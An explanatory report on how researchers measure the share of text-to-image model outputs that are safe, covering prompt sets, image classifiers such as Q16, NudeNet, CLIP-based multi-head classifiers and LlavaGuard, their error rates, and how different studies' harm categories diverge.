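# Sorting Generated Images into Harm Categories and Measuring the Share That Is Safe

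## What the safe ratio measures

The safe ratio is the share of a text-to-image model's output that a classifier judges to be safe. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or the generator inside ChatGPT, turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. Researchers use the ratio to compare models and to check whether a safety measure works, and companies publish similar figures when they release a product. The ratio also depends on the prompts and the classifier, and changing either can move it by ten percentage points or more even if the model stays the same.

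### One evaluation from start to end

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) began with 1,434 prompts from four sources. Five hundred were toxic posts from the message board 4chan whose sentence structure resembled image captions. The team found another 404 by searching Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for words linked to unsafe content. They wrote 30 more from a template with a slot for an explicit phrase. As a baseline, they used 500 harmless captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects.

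Each of the 1,434 prompts went to four models: Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, and open stand-ins for OpenAI's DALL·E and DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion starts every picture from random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield both safe and unsafe images. Qu and colleagues generated three images per prompt with each model, for a total of 17,208.

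The 17,208 images were too many to label by hand, so the team labelled 800 images themselves, trained a classifier on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier then gave each of the 17,208 images a yes or no for five harm categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. An image with at least one yes counted as unsafe, which this report calls the any-category rule. Under this rule, 14.56% of the images counted as unsafe, giving a safe ratio of 85.44%.

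The average combines very different unsafe rates. The template prompts produced unsafe images 50.56% of the time, and the harmless captions did so 0.50% of the time. Without the captions, the same labels on the same models give an unsafe rate of about 22%. Because the team chose most of the prompts to provoke unsafe output, neither average is a forecast of what ordinary users will see.

### The definition and its many names

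The formula is a simple division:

safe ratio = number of generated images classed as safe ÷ number of images judged

When the judge (the classifier that scores the images) puts every image in one of two classes, the unsafe rate is one minus the safe ratio. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, write the unsafe rate as a probability. Draw a prompt from a distribution π, let the model generate an image y for it, and ask how often the judge G returns 1, meaning unsafe:

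q(G, π) = Pr[G(y) = 1]

The percentage in a paper is an estimate of q from a finite sample. Because q depends on both G and π, an unsafe rate means little unless the paper names the judge and the prompt set. For one model trained by Friedrich and colleagues, four judges gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3% on the same images. With a single judge, that model's unsafe rate was 1.2% on 1,000 harmless prompts and 18.3% on 9,000 adversarial ones.

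These are image-level rates, which count every image. Some studies instead report a prompt-level rate, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe image in a fixed number of tries. Suppose ten prompts get three images each and six of the thirty images are unsafe. The image-level rate is 20%. The prompt-level rate is also 20% if two prompts produced all six unsafe images, but 60% if six prompts produced one each.

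Few papers use the term "safe ratio". Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, call it the SAFE rate, while Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, report its complement, the unsafe ratio. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, use an older name, inappropriate probability. Their benchmark, I2P (inappropriate image prompts), contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, and many later studies use it. All three teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on sexual prompts from I2P, but they used different judges to decide which images were unsafe. The unsafe rate was 35% for Schramowski and colleagues, 32.1% for Zhao and colleagues and 72.64% for Jing and colleagues, who took their selection of prompts from an earlier study.

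Metrics with similar names can also follow different rules. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if Q16, a general classifier for offensive content, flagged it or if the nudity detector NudeNet found exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) combines the same two detectors in its "inappropriate proportion", but its NudeNet classes include exposed feet, armpits and bellies. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses Q16 alone and reports a rate of 48.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, while Schramowski and colleagues reported 39%. Adding NudeNet to Q16 cannot lower the rate on the same images, so the difference of about ten points must come from some other part of the set-up.

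Refused requests complicate the count further, because a commercial generator often returns no image to judge. *InGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a safeguard built into the generator, counts a blocked request as safe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images separately. When one of the two new models was tested on sexual prompts designed to break the rules, it gave a safe image for 10.4% of prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image got through for 0.52%. From these figures, an evaluator could report 10.4% safe (safe images per prompt), about 95% (safe images per image shown) or 99.5% (with blocks counted as safe).

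| Name | Used by | What it counts | Good direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE rate | Zhao and colleagues | images classed as safe | higher |
| Safety rate | *InGuard* | requests that end in a safe image or a block | higher |
| Unsafe ratio | Jing and colleagues | images classed as unsafe | lower |
| Inappropriate probability | Schramowski and colleagues | images that either of two detectors flags | lower |
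| Risk hit ratio | *InGuard* | images flagged as risky, as a test of the prompts | lower for a generator, higher for a prompt set meant to provoke |
| Harmful rate | general usage | outputs classed as harmful | lower |
| Attack success rate | general usage | attack attempts that produce an unsafe image | lower for a defender, higher for an attacker |

### How a judge arrives at a label

Many judges start from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an image. Images with similar content get similar lists. CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, produces embeddings for both images and text in the same space. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at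 right angles.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Q16 as software that embeds an image with CLIP and matches the result against a fixed set of stored embeddings, one of which stands for safe content. If the image matches any of the others, Q16 counts it as unsafe.

Other classifiers return a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each kind of content they cover. A threshold turns the score into a label, so an image that scores 0.7 for nudity is labelled unsafe at a threshold of 0.6 and safe at 0.8. For NudeNet, *SHIFT* uses 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset the detector's false alarms at lower thresholds. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the image is unsafe only if someone has calibrated the scores against labelled images.

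Classifiers also differ in the labels they can assign. A binary classifier labels each image safe or unsafe. A single-label classifier assigns each image exactly one category from a list, so a picture of a bloody attack under a racist banner has to go under either violence or hate. A multi-label classifier evaluates each category separately and can assign both. Qu and colleagues labelled 800 images by hand, marking 580 as safe and giving the other 220 a total of 246 category labels. Because some images have more than one label, the category rates do not add up to the unsafe rate. In that study, the five category rates for Stable Diffusion sum to 20.79%, while its unsafe rate was 18.92%.

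The early tools covered little beyond nudity. NudeNet, from 2019, locates exposed body parts. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 uses CLIP embeddings to flag sexual content. Q16, also from 2022, covers much more but gives only a binary label. In 2023 Qu and colleagues built a multi-head classifier with one output per harm category. Vision-language judges came next. They take an image and a written instruction or policy, and return text or a probability. Friedrich and colleagues used three of them (LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2) alongside the Stable Diffusion filter. Several papers from 2026 still score their images with NudeNet and Q16.

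### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its labels with those of people. The following table, called a confusion matrix, shows this comparison for 100 hypothetical images.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People: safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The judge reports a safe ratio of 76%, and the people would have reported 80%. The eight safe images that the judge flagged are false positives, and the four unsafe images that it passed are misses, or false negatives. The standard error measures all come from these four cells:

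| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all labels that are right | 88/100 = 88% |
| Precision | share of flagged images that are truly unsafe | 16/24 = 67% |
| Recall | share of truly unsafe images that the judge flags | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of truly safe images that the judge flags | 8/80 = 10% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
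| Kappa | agreement beyond what chance would give | 0.65 |

Accuracy is a weak guide when most images are safe. A judge that passed every image would be 80% accurate here but have a recall of zero. Precision depends on the mix of images. If the original judge, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, were given 100 images of which only two were unsafe, it would flag on average 1.6 unsafe images and 9.8 safe ones. Its precision would drop to 14%, and it would report an unsafe rate of 11.4% instead of 2%. Its recall and false-positive rate would not change, which is why corrections of the safe ratio start from those two.

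Kappa adjusts the agreement rate for chance. The judge and people agree on 88% of the images. If the judge had assigned its 24 flags at random, the two would still have agreed on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 65.6% of the images. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

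Kappa can also measure agreement between people, which shows how reliable the "true" labels in a confusion matrix are. The three labellers in the study by Qu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.49 (in Fleiss's version, which allows more than two labellers), and a majority vote settled their disagreements. The study measured its classifier's reported precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.78 against the labels chosen by that vote.

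### Blocking images and scoring models

A company can use a classifier to withhold images in a product, and a researcher can use the same classifier to score a model. The same errors have different consequences in the two uses.

In a product, a false positive denies a user a harmless picture, and a miss shows them a harmful one. Which error is worse depends on the audience. Schramowski and colleagues point out that an adult artist may find nudity in an oil painting acceptable, while for a child it is a problem. False positives can be common. *InGuard* tested a conventional pair of filters, one on the prompt and one on the finished image, with five generators. The pair blocked between 9.3% and 10.6% of the requests for which both the prompt and the unfiltered image were harmless.

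In a study, individual wrong labels harm no one and matter only through their effect on the total. Misses raise the safe ratio and false positives lower it, so they can cancel out. If there are four of each in 100 images, the ratio is still correct, but a filter that made the same errors would have shown unsafe images to four users and blocked safe images for four others.

Even a low, constant rate of false positives, however, can ruin a measurement. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, the strongest setting of their safety method cut the inappropriate probability from 39% to 9%. They put their classifiers' false-positive rate at roughly the same 9%, and assumed that most of the remaining flags were mistakes. A generator that never produced an inappropriate image would therefore still score about 9%, making it indistinguishable from theirs on this test.

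Using the same classifier to filter images and to measure the safe ratio also distorts the measurement. If a product withholds every image that a classifier flags, the remaining images will be 100% safe according to that classifier, however many unsafe images it missed. The problem is milder when the classifier is used to clean the training data and then to score the trained model's images. Because Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard for both of these steps, they also scored all the generated images with three other classifiers.

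## How classifiers assign images to harm categories

Most classifiers that sort images into harm categories start from an embedding and turn it into a separate answer for each category. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues did this with five small networks, called heads, one per category. Later developers copied the design, and the code is public, so readers can follow an image through it from start to end. Other methods compare the embedding with stored text, detect exposed body parts, or take a written policy as input.

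### Five heads on one encoder

The 800 hand-labelled images came in equal shares from the four prompt sets. Qu and colleagues labelled 68 of them disturbing, 50 political, 48 sexually explicit, 45 violent and 35 hateful. They used 480 images for training and 320 for testing. If each category was split in the same proportion, the hateful head had about 21 positive examples for training and 14 for testing, and the violent head had about 27 and 18.

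The team had too few examples to train an image classifier from scratch, so they used CLIP's image encoder, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. They froze the encoder, so the new training did not change it. The encoder turns each image into 768 numbers, and the new training only has to find which combinations of those numbers go with, for example, violence or nudity.

Each head does this in two layers. The first layer forms 384 weighted sums of the 768 numbers and replaces any negative result with zero. The second combines the 384 results into one number, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. For an image x and one head, the code that Qu and colleagues released computes:

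z = CLIP(x), a list of 768 numbers

h = N(max(0, Az + a)), a list of 384 numbers

s = σ(b·h + d), a single score, where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

N is a rescaling step. Training adjusts A, a, b and d separately for each head, about 296,000 numbers in all. To limit memorisation, the code switches off a random half of the 384 results at each training step. A score above 0.5 flags the image in that category, and an image with any flag counts as unsafe.

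Suppose the labellers called the earlier example, the bloody attack under a racist banner, both violent and hateful. The scores below are invented.

| Head | Score | Flag | Correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 0.03 | no | no | 0.03 |
| Violent | 0.91 | yes | yes | 0.09 |
| Disturbing | 0.38 | no | no | 0.48 |
| Hateful | 0.72 | yes | yes | 0.33 |
| Political | 0.22 | no | no | 0.25 |

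This image counts once as unsafe and once in each of two categories. The five scores can sum to more than 1, here 2.26, because each head has its own sigmoid. A single-label classifier usually divides a total of 1 among its categories, so a score of 0.91 for violence would leave at most 0.09 for hate.

The last column is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The code uses binary cross-entropy, which for a score s and a correct answer y (1 for yes, 0 for no) is:

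L = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

The loss is close to zero when the score is near the correct answer and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong one. In the example, the disturbing head has the largest loss even though its flag is correct, because its score of 0.38 is well above the correct answer of 0. The code trains the heads one at a time, so an error in one has no effect on the others.

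Some categories are rare. Only 4.4% of the 800 images are hateful, for example, so a head that always output "no" for that category would be right more than 95% of the time. The code therefore samples training images so that, on average, half of each batch of 64 belongs to the category. With about 21 hateful images to train on, each one appears around ten times per pass through the data and more than 300 times over the 31 passes.

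This balancing also changes the meaning of the scores. If the hateful head fitted the balanced mixture perfectly, an image with a score of 0.5 would have a 4.4% chance of being hateful, the same as an image drawn at random from the 800. An image would need a score of about 0.96 to have an even chance of being hateful. The code still uses 0.5 as the threshold for every head.

The released code also labels some images oddly. An image is a positive example for the violent head if at least two of the three labellers called it violent. If exactly one did, the code leaves the image with its overall label of safe or unsafe. An image that all three labellers found disturbing, but only one found violent, is therefore used to train the violent head as an example of violence. As a result, the heads may have had somewhat more positive examples than the published counts suggest.

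### The held-out test

Qu and colleagues compared their classifier with three others on the 320 test images: the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, Q16, and a version of Q16 that they had trained further on their own labelled images. These three give only a safe-or-unsafe answer, so the team used the any-category rule to combine the outputs of its classifier's five heads into a single answer of the same kind.

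| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flagged ÷ truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Q16 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| Q16, trained further | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Five heads | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, is not in the paper. It is the number of images a classifier flagged divided by the number the labellers called unsafe, so it shows how far off the reported unsafe rate would be. On these images, Q16 would have overstated the unsafe rate by about half, and the five heads would have understated it by a tenth.

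In this comparison, training data mattered more than the number of heads. Further training on the team's images raised Q16's F1 from 0.59 to 0.80, and switching to five heads added only another 0.02. The two classifiers at the bottom of the table were trained on labels from the same three people whose labels served as the correct answers. The Stable Diffusion filter was built to detect sexual content, not political or hateful images.

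The test set is also small. Judging from its figures, it has about 90 unsafe images, so the recall of 0.78 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The lead in F1 over the retrained Q16 could easily be due to chance. The hateful head has only about 14 positive test images, so a single image changes its recall by about seven points. The safe-or-unsafe comparison hides category errors, because a violent image counts as a success even if only the political head flagged it.

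The result probably looks better than it should, because the code of Qu and colleagues uses the test images to select the heads as well as to test them. After every training pass, the code measures each head's accuracy on the test images, and it saves the most accurate version.

The test images were also closely related to the training images. The 30 template prompts gave 360 images, and the team labelled 200 of them, six or seven per prompt. The code splits the data by image, not by prompt, so nearly every template prompt must have supplied images to both the training and test sets. If the labellers found about half of the template images unsafe, as the classifier later did, these 30 prompts account for roughly 100 of the 220 unsafe images.

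The error rates also do not carry over to the full evaluation. Template images made up a quarter of the labelled sample but only 2% of the 17,208 images that the classifier later judged. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged about ten of roughly 230 safe images, or between 4% and 5%. But it flagged only 0.50% of the 6,000 images from harmless captions, including any it flagged correctly. Nearly all the false positives must have come from the provocative prompts, so an evaluation with a different mix of prompts would have a different false-positive rate.

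Testing a classifier on images from the same pool as its training images does not show how it performs on other pools. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five heads had an F1 of 0.94 on the *Unsafe Diffusion* images but no higher than 0.50 on two other data sets. The first score may be higher because the *Unsafe Diffusion* images possibly included the training images.

### A head with four examples

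*Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks and repairs the output of open image generators. Its classifier follows the same design, with a frozen CLIP encoder, five two-layer heads and a 60/40 split. The categories are different: nudity, public figures, "not safe for work" (which here covers violence, blood and hate), political sensitivity and cultural sensitivity.

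The data are far less even than in *Unsafe Diffusion*. Of 1,014 images, 440 show public figures, 273 are politically sensitive, 26 are not safe for work, 18 show nudity and only 4 are culturally sensitive. The remaining 253 are harmless. A 60/40 split leaves the cultural head with two or three positive examples for training and one or two for testing. With two test examples, the measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Overall accuracy would barely reflect this head's performance, because the 713 images of public figures and politics would dominate it.

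The six category counts add up to 1,014, the total number of images, so each image has a single label. This causes a problem when each category has its own head. A picture of a naked politician must be labeled either nudity or public figures, and the head for the other category then trains on it as a negative example.

A wrong category matters more in the system of Cai and colleagues than in a safe ratio, because the category determines the repair. The system blurs part of the image for nudity or a public figure, and it rewrites the prompt and generates a new image for the other three categories. If the political head flags a nude image and the nudity head does not, the any-category rule still correctly marks the image as unsafe, but the system applies the wrong repair.

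### Comparing an image with text

A classifier can also use CLIP without heads, by measuring how close an image is to a text description of something harmful. The Stable Diffusion filter works this way. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), it stores text embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks any image that is closer to one of them than a preset threshold allows. A developer can add a concept by writing a phrase and choosing a threshold, without labelling any images for training. But the phrase has to capture the harm, and a word like "hateful" describes few images.

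Q16 replaces the written phrases with ones that training finds. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) introduced it as a tool for documenting image collections, and its name comes from a question in a standard questionnaire about data sets, which asks whether any of the content might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. The original version stores two text embeddings, u for inappropriate content and v for acceptable content. An image with embedding z counts as inappropriate if:

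cos(z, u) > cos(z, v)

The two embeddings, u and v, start as ordinary sentences saying that the image is about something negative or something positive. Training then adjusts them, with CLIP frozen, until they separate a set of labelled images as well as possible. The trained embeddings no longer match any sentence, and researchers call them soft prompts. Sixty training images were enough for an accuracy above 90%.

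The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. The study treated 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and 712 with a mean above 3.5 as acceptable. In repeated tests on images left out of training, the best version of the classifier classified 96.3% of images correctly.

That figure leaves out the hard cases, because the study dropped the 1,267 images with intermediate ratings. Q16 was right on 70% of the generated images in *Unsafe Diffusion*, which included borderline ones, while labeling every image "safe" would have been right on about 73%. The two studies also used different definitions, since a picture of a politician can be "political" without being morally bad.

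Q16's designers also intended it to flag images for people to check, so they made it deliberately cautious to catch everything a person might want to review. It flagged about 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They advised against removing images based on a flag alone and warned that the classifier may mainly reflect the moral views of its 2,716 raters. An evaluation that counts every Q16 flag as an unsafe image skips the human check, which helps explain the overstated unsafe rate in the table above.

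### Body parts and commercial heads

NudeNet consists of a detector and a classifier. The detector draws a box around each exposed body part and gives the part a name and a score. The classifier labels the whole image as explicit or not. Its makers trained the whole network on about 160,000 automatically labelled images. The classifier does not build on CLIP, as Qu and colleagues explain in *UnsafeBench*.

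Papers that report a NudeNet rate may have used either tool. With the detector, the evaluator also has to decide which body parts count, and *SHIFT* counts even exposed feet and armpits. The detector's boxes help explain its results because a person can quickly see whether it has mislabeled something, such as an elbow. NudeNet cannot detect harmful content unrelated to nudity, such as a swastika.

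Commercial services use finer categories. Hive, a company that sells content moderation, has a multi-head classifier with separate heads for sexual activity, sex toys, underwear, swimwear and much else. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation, each head has at least one positive class and a negative class, such as "yes_sex_toy" and "no_sex_toy". The heads score the image independently, so an image can score 0.99 for "no_sexual_activity" and still show nudity.

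Several heads overlap by design. The broad head for explicit content includes drawings and artwork, while a narrower head covers only photographs and realistic or pornographic images. A classical painting of a nude should therefore be classed as explicit by the broad head and harmless by the narrow one. Hive lets customers decide which classes matter to them. For example, a customer who tolerates swimwear can exempt images that score above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "swimwear". Two evaluators who make different choices could run the same images through the service and correctly report different safe ratios.

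### Judges that read a policy

In a vision-language judge, a language model receives the image features and the text of the policy. The harm categories are part of that text, so changing them does not require a new network.

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained two such judges, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The default policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. For each category, the policy lists what an image should not show and what it can show. Users can move an item from one list to the other or allow a whole category. The judge returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that fits best and a short rationale.

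A general vision-language model does not reliably follow such edits. In the examples Helff and colleagues examined, their starting model recognised what was in the images but gave much the same ratings whatever the policy said. They therefore added examples with edited policies to the training data. For some unsafe images, they edited the policy to allow the image's category and changed the correct answer to safe. For others, they allowed up to three unrelated categories and kept the correct answer as unsafe, which penalises a model that answers "safe" whenever it finds an exception in the policy. These additions brought the data set to 5,466 examples, including 824 for testing.

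The team also introduced a measure of this flexibility, the policy exception rate, which is the share of correct judgments among the examples whose answer was switched. It covers only categories that are switched off. A user who adds a tenth category to the policy relies on what the underlying model has already learned about that harm, and the policy exception rate does not measure how well this works.

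ImageGuard, the judge in *T2ISafety*, also uses category definitions and assigns each image to a single category. Its nine categories of unsafe content include humiliation, identity documents and violations of intellectual property. Li and colleagues had ten people label 68,000 images, some for unsafe content and others for the age, gender and race of the people shown. As with Q16, most of the improvement came from labelled data. Training on these images raised the underlying model's F1 from 0.55 to 0.84, and adding a second loss and extra layers that direct the language model to relevant parts of the image raised it to 0.86.

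On its builders' own test images, ImageGuard's F1 score was 0.93 for sexual content, 0.74 for violence, 0.62 for hate and 0.47 for humiliation. A safe ratio measured with ImageGuard is therefore more reliable for a generator whose main problem is nudity than for one that produces degrading pictures of people.

Another method is to ask about one guideline at a time and have the model answer yes or no. Before it writes a word, a language model computes a number for every possible next word. If these numbers are m for "yes" and n for "no", the score for the guideline is:

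p = e^m ÷ (e^m + e^n)

This gives each guideline a score between 0 and 1, much like the output of a head, and an evaluator can set a threshold for the score. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) has separate policies for sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. These policies are narrow, so its makers relabelled as acceptable some images that other data sets class as "sexual" or "violence". Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is instead meant to check conversations between people and AI systems that include images. Helff and colleagues, whose own judge competes with it, found it insufficient for moderating images that are not part of a conversation.

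A general-purpose model can also classify images without special training, but the result depends on the wording of the request. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues tried three prompts with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. A simple request to classify the image as safe or unsafe gave an F1 of 0.61. Adding definitions of the harm categories raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. Because such models often reply in whole sentences, the team trained a second language model to turn the replies into labels. The team counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", reasoning that the image must have triggered the vision model's safeguards.

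### Weighing the designs

When finished classifiers are compared, it is hard to tell whether differences come from their design or their training data. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training three designs on the same images, which covered 11 harm categories. On test images from the same collection, separate heads on CLIP reached an F1 of 0.859, a fine-tuned vision-language model 0.844 and soft prompts 0.687. GPT-4V, which was not trained on these images, reached 0.717. Small heads can therefore match a much larger model on images like those they were trained on, but the vision-language model beat them on all five outside data sets.

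| Design | Result for one image | Adding a category | Several harms at once | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a frozen encoder | one score per category | label images and train one more head | yes | scores only |
| Stored concepts (Stable Diffusion filter) | block or pass | write a phrase and set a threshold | not in the output | nearest concept |
| Soft prompts (Q16) | safe or unsafe | label images and train another pair | only with one pair per category | none |
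| Body-part detection (NudeNet) | boxes with names and scores | label new boxes and retrain | several body parts | location in the image |
| Judge that names a category (LlavaGuard, ImageGuard) | rating and one category | edit the policy | no | written rationale (LlavaGuard) |
| Yes-or-no question per guideline | one probability per guideline | write another guideline | yes | scores only |

Adding heads is the way to cover many categories with the least computation. The encoder processes each image once, and each further head adds a negligible 300,000 or so multiplications. Vision-language judges need more computation, though how much more depends on their size. The smaller LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one data-centre graphics card, so it could judge the 17,208 images of *Unsafe Diffusion* in about 22 minutes. Qu and colleagues reported that GPT-4V took 50 minutes and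 cost $20 per 1,000 images, so the same set would have taken more than 14 hours and cost about $340. They found that researchers preferred small classifiers for this reason.

Adding a category to a multi-head classifier leaves the existing heads unchanged, so earlier results stay comparable. Labelling is the main expense, since people have to check the old images as well as the new ones for the added harm. Otherwise, training would treat unlabelled examples of that harm as negatives. Adding a category to a vision-language judge means editing its prompt, which takes minutes, but the new text becomes part of the instructions for every category and may change the judge's other answers. The builder still needs labelled images to test whether the edit worked.

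Overlapping harms affect category rates but hardly change the safe ratio. A judge that names one category per image understates the rates of any other harms in it. Separate heads avoid this only if the training labels record every harm in an image. *UnsafeBench* labels each image with only its predominant category and trains each head to treat images from the other ten categories as safe. A head for hate trained on this data would learn to pass some hateful images because they were labeled as violent.

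Written rationales may be the strongest argument for vision-language judges, since a person can read why an image failed, but they should be read with some caution. Helff and colleagues had a model write the rationales for LlavaGuard's training after giving it the correct rating and category, because rationales written without that help were often incoherent or ignored the policy. LlavaGuard therefore trained on justifications for answers that were already fixed, and it may produce an equally fluent justification for a wrong rating.

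## Where the categories come from and how guidelines differ

A judge counts only the harms on its list, so the choice of list affects every safe ratio it produces. Many researchers take their harm categories from a company's content policy. *Unsafe Diffusion*, by Qu and colleagues, instead derives its categories from generated images, and it describes theFULL procedure in enough detail to show what such a procedure can miss.

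### Five categories from 160 images

The team started with 4,047 prompts, of which 2,470 were toxic 4chan posts and 1,577 came from searching Lexica for 34 words from the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Stable Diffusion, with its safety filter removed, made three images per prompt, or 12,141 images. Q16 flagged 4,840 of them (39.9%), and the team worked only with those.

Qu and colleagues grouped the flagged images by applying k-means to the images' CLIP embeddings. This algorithm divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to its cluster's centre. The team tried between 2 and 50 clusters, settled on 16, and took the ten images nearest to each centre. Two of the researchers wrote a short description, or code, for each of these 160 images, such as "fighting scenes". They agreed on a common list of codes and coded all the images again, with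 an agreement (kappa) of 0.74. They then merged related codes into themes.

| Theme | Images | Clusters | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 36 | 3 | male nudity, female nudity, sexual activity |
| Disturbing | 26 | 2 | distorted faces, human flesh, broken bones |
| Political | 15 | 2 | politicians, protests |
| Hateful | 13 | 2 | defaming a race, Holocaust scenes |
| Violent | 8 | 2 | fighting scenes, blood |
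| Nothing evidently unsafe | 68 | 5 | unreadable text, comics, ruins and garbage |

The image counts add up to 166 because some images have more than one code. The five unsafe themes became the five harm categories, and the team wrote their definitions to match the DALL·E policy and Hive's documentation.

The categories came only from images that Q16 had flagged. Nobody looked for themes in the other 7,301 images, so a harm that Q16 tends to miss could not become a category. The procedure also favours common harms, since a rare kind of image is unlikely to dominate a cluster or lie near its centre. The DALL·E policy had a section on self-harm, so some of the search words may have concerned it, but no self-harm cluster appeared. Qu and colleagues give self-harm as an example of what their categories leave out.

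Some of the codes are also broader than the category names suggest. "Male nudity", the largest of the three sexual codes, includes shirtless men. "Distorted faces" is the largest of the disturbing codes, and early image generators often distorted faces by accident, so the disturbing category may partly measure poor drawing. That could help explain why DALL·E mini, the stand-in for the first DALL·E, had the highest rate of disturbing images among the four generators, at 8.06%.

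The five categories then shaped the test prompts. The team used 66 search words, between 11 and 17 for each category, to find the 404 Lexica prompts for the main evaluation. The 30 phrases in the template prompts covered the same five harms. Self-harm was not among them, so the prompts were unlikely to elicit images of it, even from a generator that readily produced them, and the classifier had no head to detect them.

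### Five taxonomies side by side

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues switched to the 11 categories of the DALL·E policy, which listed what OpenAI did not want people to make with its product, including much that few people would call harmful. The health category covers the treatment and prevention of disease, so a picture of a vaccination can count as unsafe. "Deception" covers major conspiracies and geopolitical events, and "spam" covers unsolicited bulk content such as casino advertisements. OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2024, but the benchmark keeps the older list.

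Helff and colleagues adapted categories for moderating text to pictures, for example by separating nudity from sexual content and adding a category for disasters. Li and colleagues drew on recent AI regulation and on the usage policies of several image services, including Midjourney and Google. Their benchmark, *T2ISafety*, has 12 tasks divided into 44 categories. Nine of the tasks cover 33 categories of unsafe content. The other 11 categories are labels for gender, age and race, which the benchmark uses to measure fairness.

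*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making Stable Diffusion safer by adding trained embeddings to every prompt. It has the shortest list, with four categories: sexually explicit, violent, political and disturbing.

| Taxonomy | Size | Self-harm | Hate | Political images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe Diffusion* | 5 categories | absent | own category | own category |
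| *UnsafeBench* | 11 categories | own category | own category, with harassment separate | own category, with conspiracies under deception |
| *LlavaGuard* | 9 categories | own category | merged with humiliation and harassment | absent |
| *T2ISafety* | 12 tasks, 44 categories | under violence | own task, with humiliation separate | politicians under privacy |
| *PromptGuard* | 4 categories | under violent | split between political and disturbing | own category |

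A photorealistic image of a peaceful street protest with no famous faces is unsafe under *Unsafe Diffusion* and *UnsafeBench*, whose definitions of political content both mention protests. *T2ISafety* and LlavaGuard's default policy have no category for it. If the protesters include a recognisable politician, the image becomes unsafe under *T2ISafety* too, as a breach of privacy.

A longer list of categories is not necessarily stricter. Under the any-category rule, adding a new kind of harm can raise the unsafe rate but not lower it, and splitting an existing category in two doesn't change it. *T2ISafety* has 33 harm categories but leaves out protest, which the five categories in *Unsafe Diffusion* cover.

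Two taxonomies can also share a category but differ on which of its images count as unsafe. Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. It assigned about 36,000 to "weapons or substance abuse" but rated only about 11,000 of those unsafe, because its guideline permits many pictures of weapons. An evaluator who counted every image in the category as unsafe would report more than three times as many. Guidelines can also differ on art. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether an artistic depiction of unsafe content is itself unsafe, and for *UnsafeBench* they ignored style and judged the content and intention.

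### Handling a contested category

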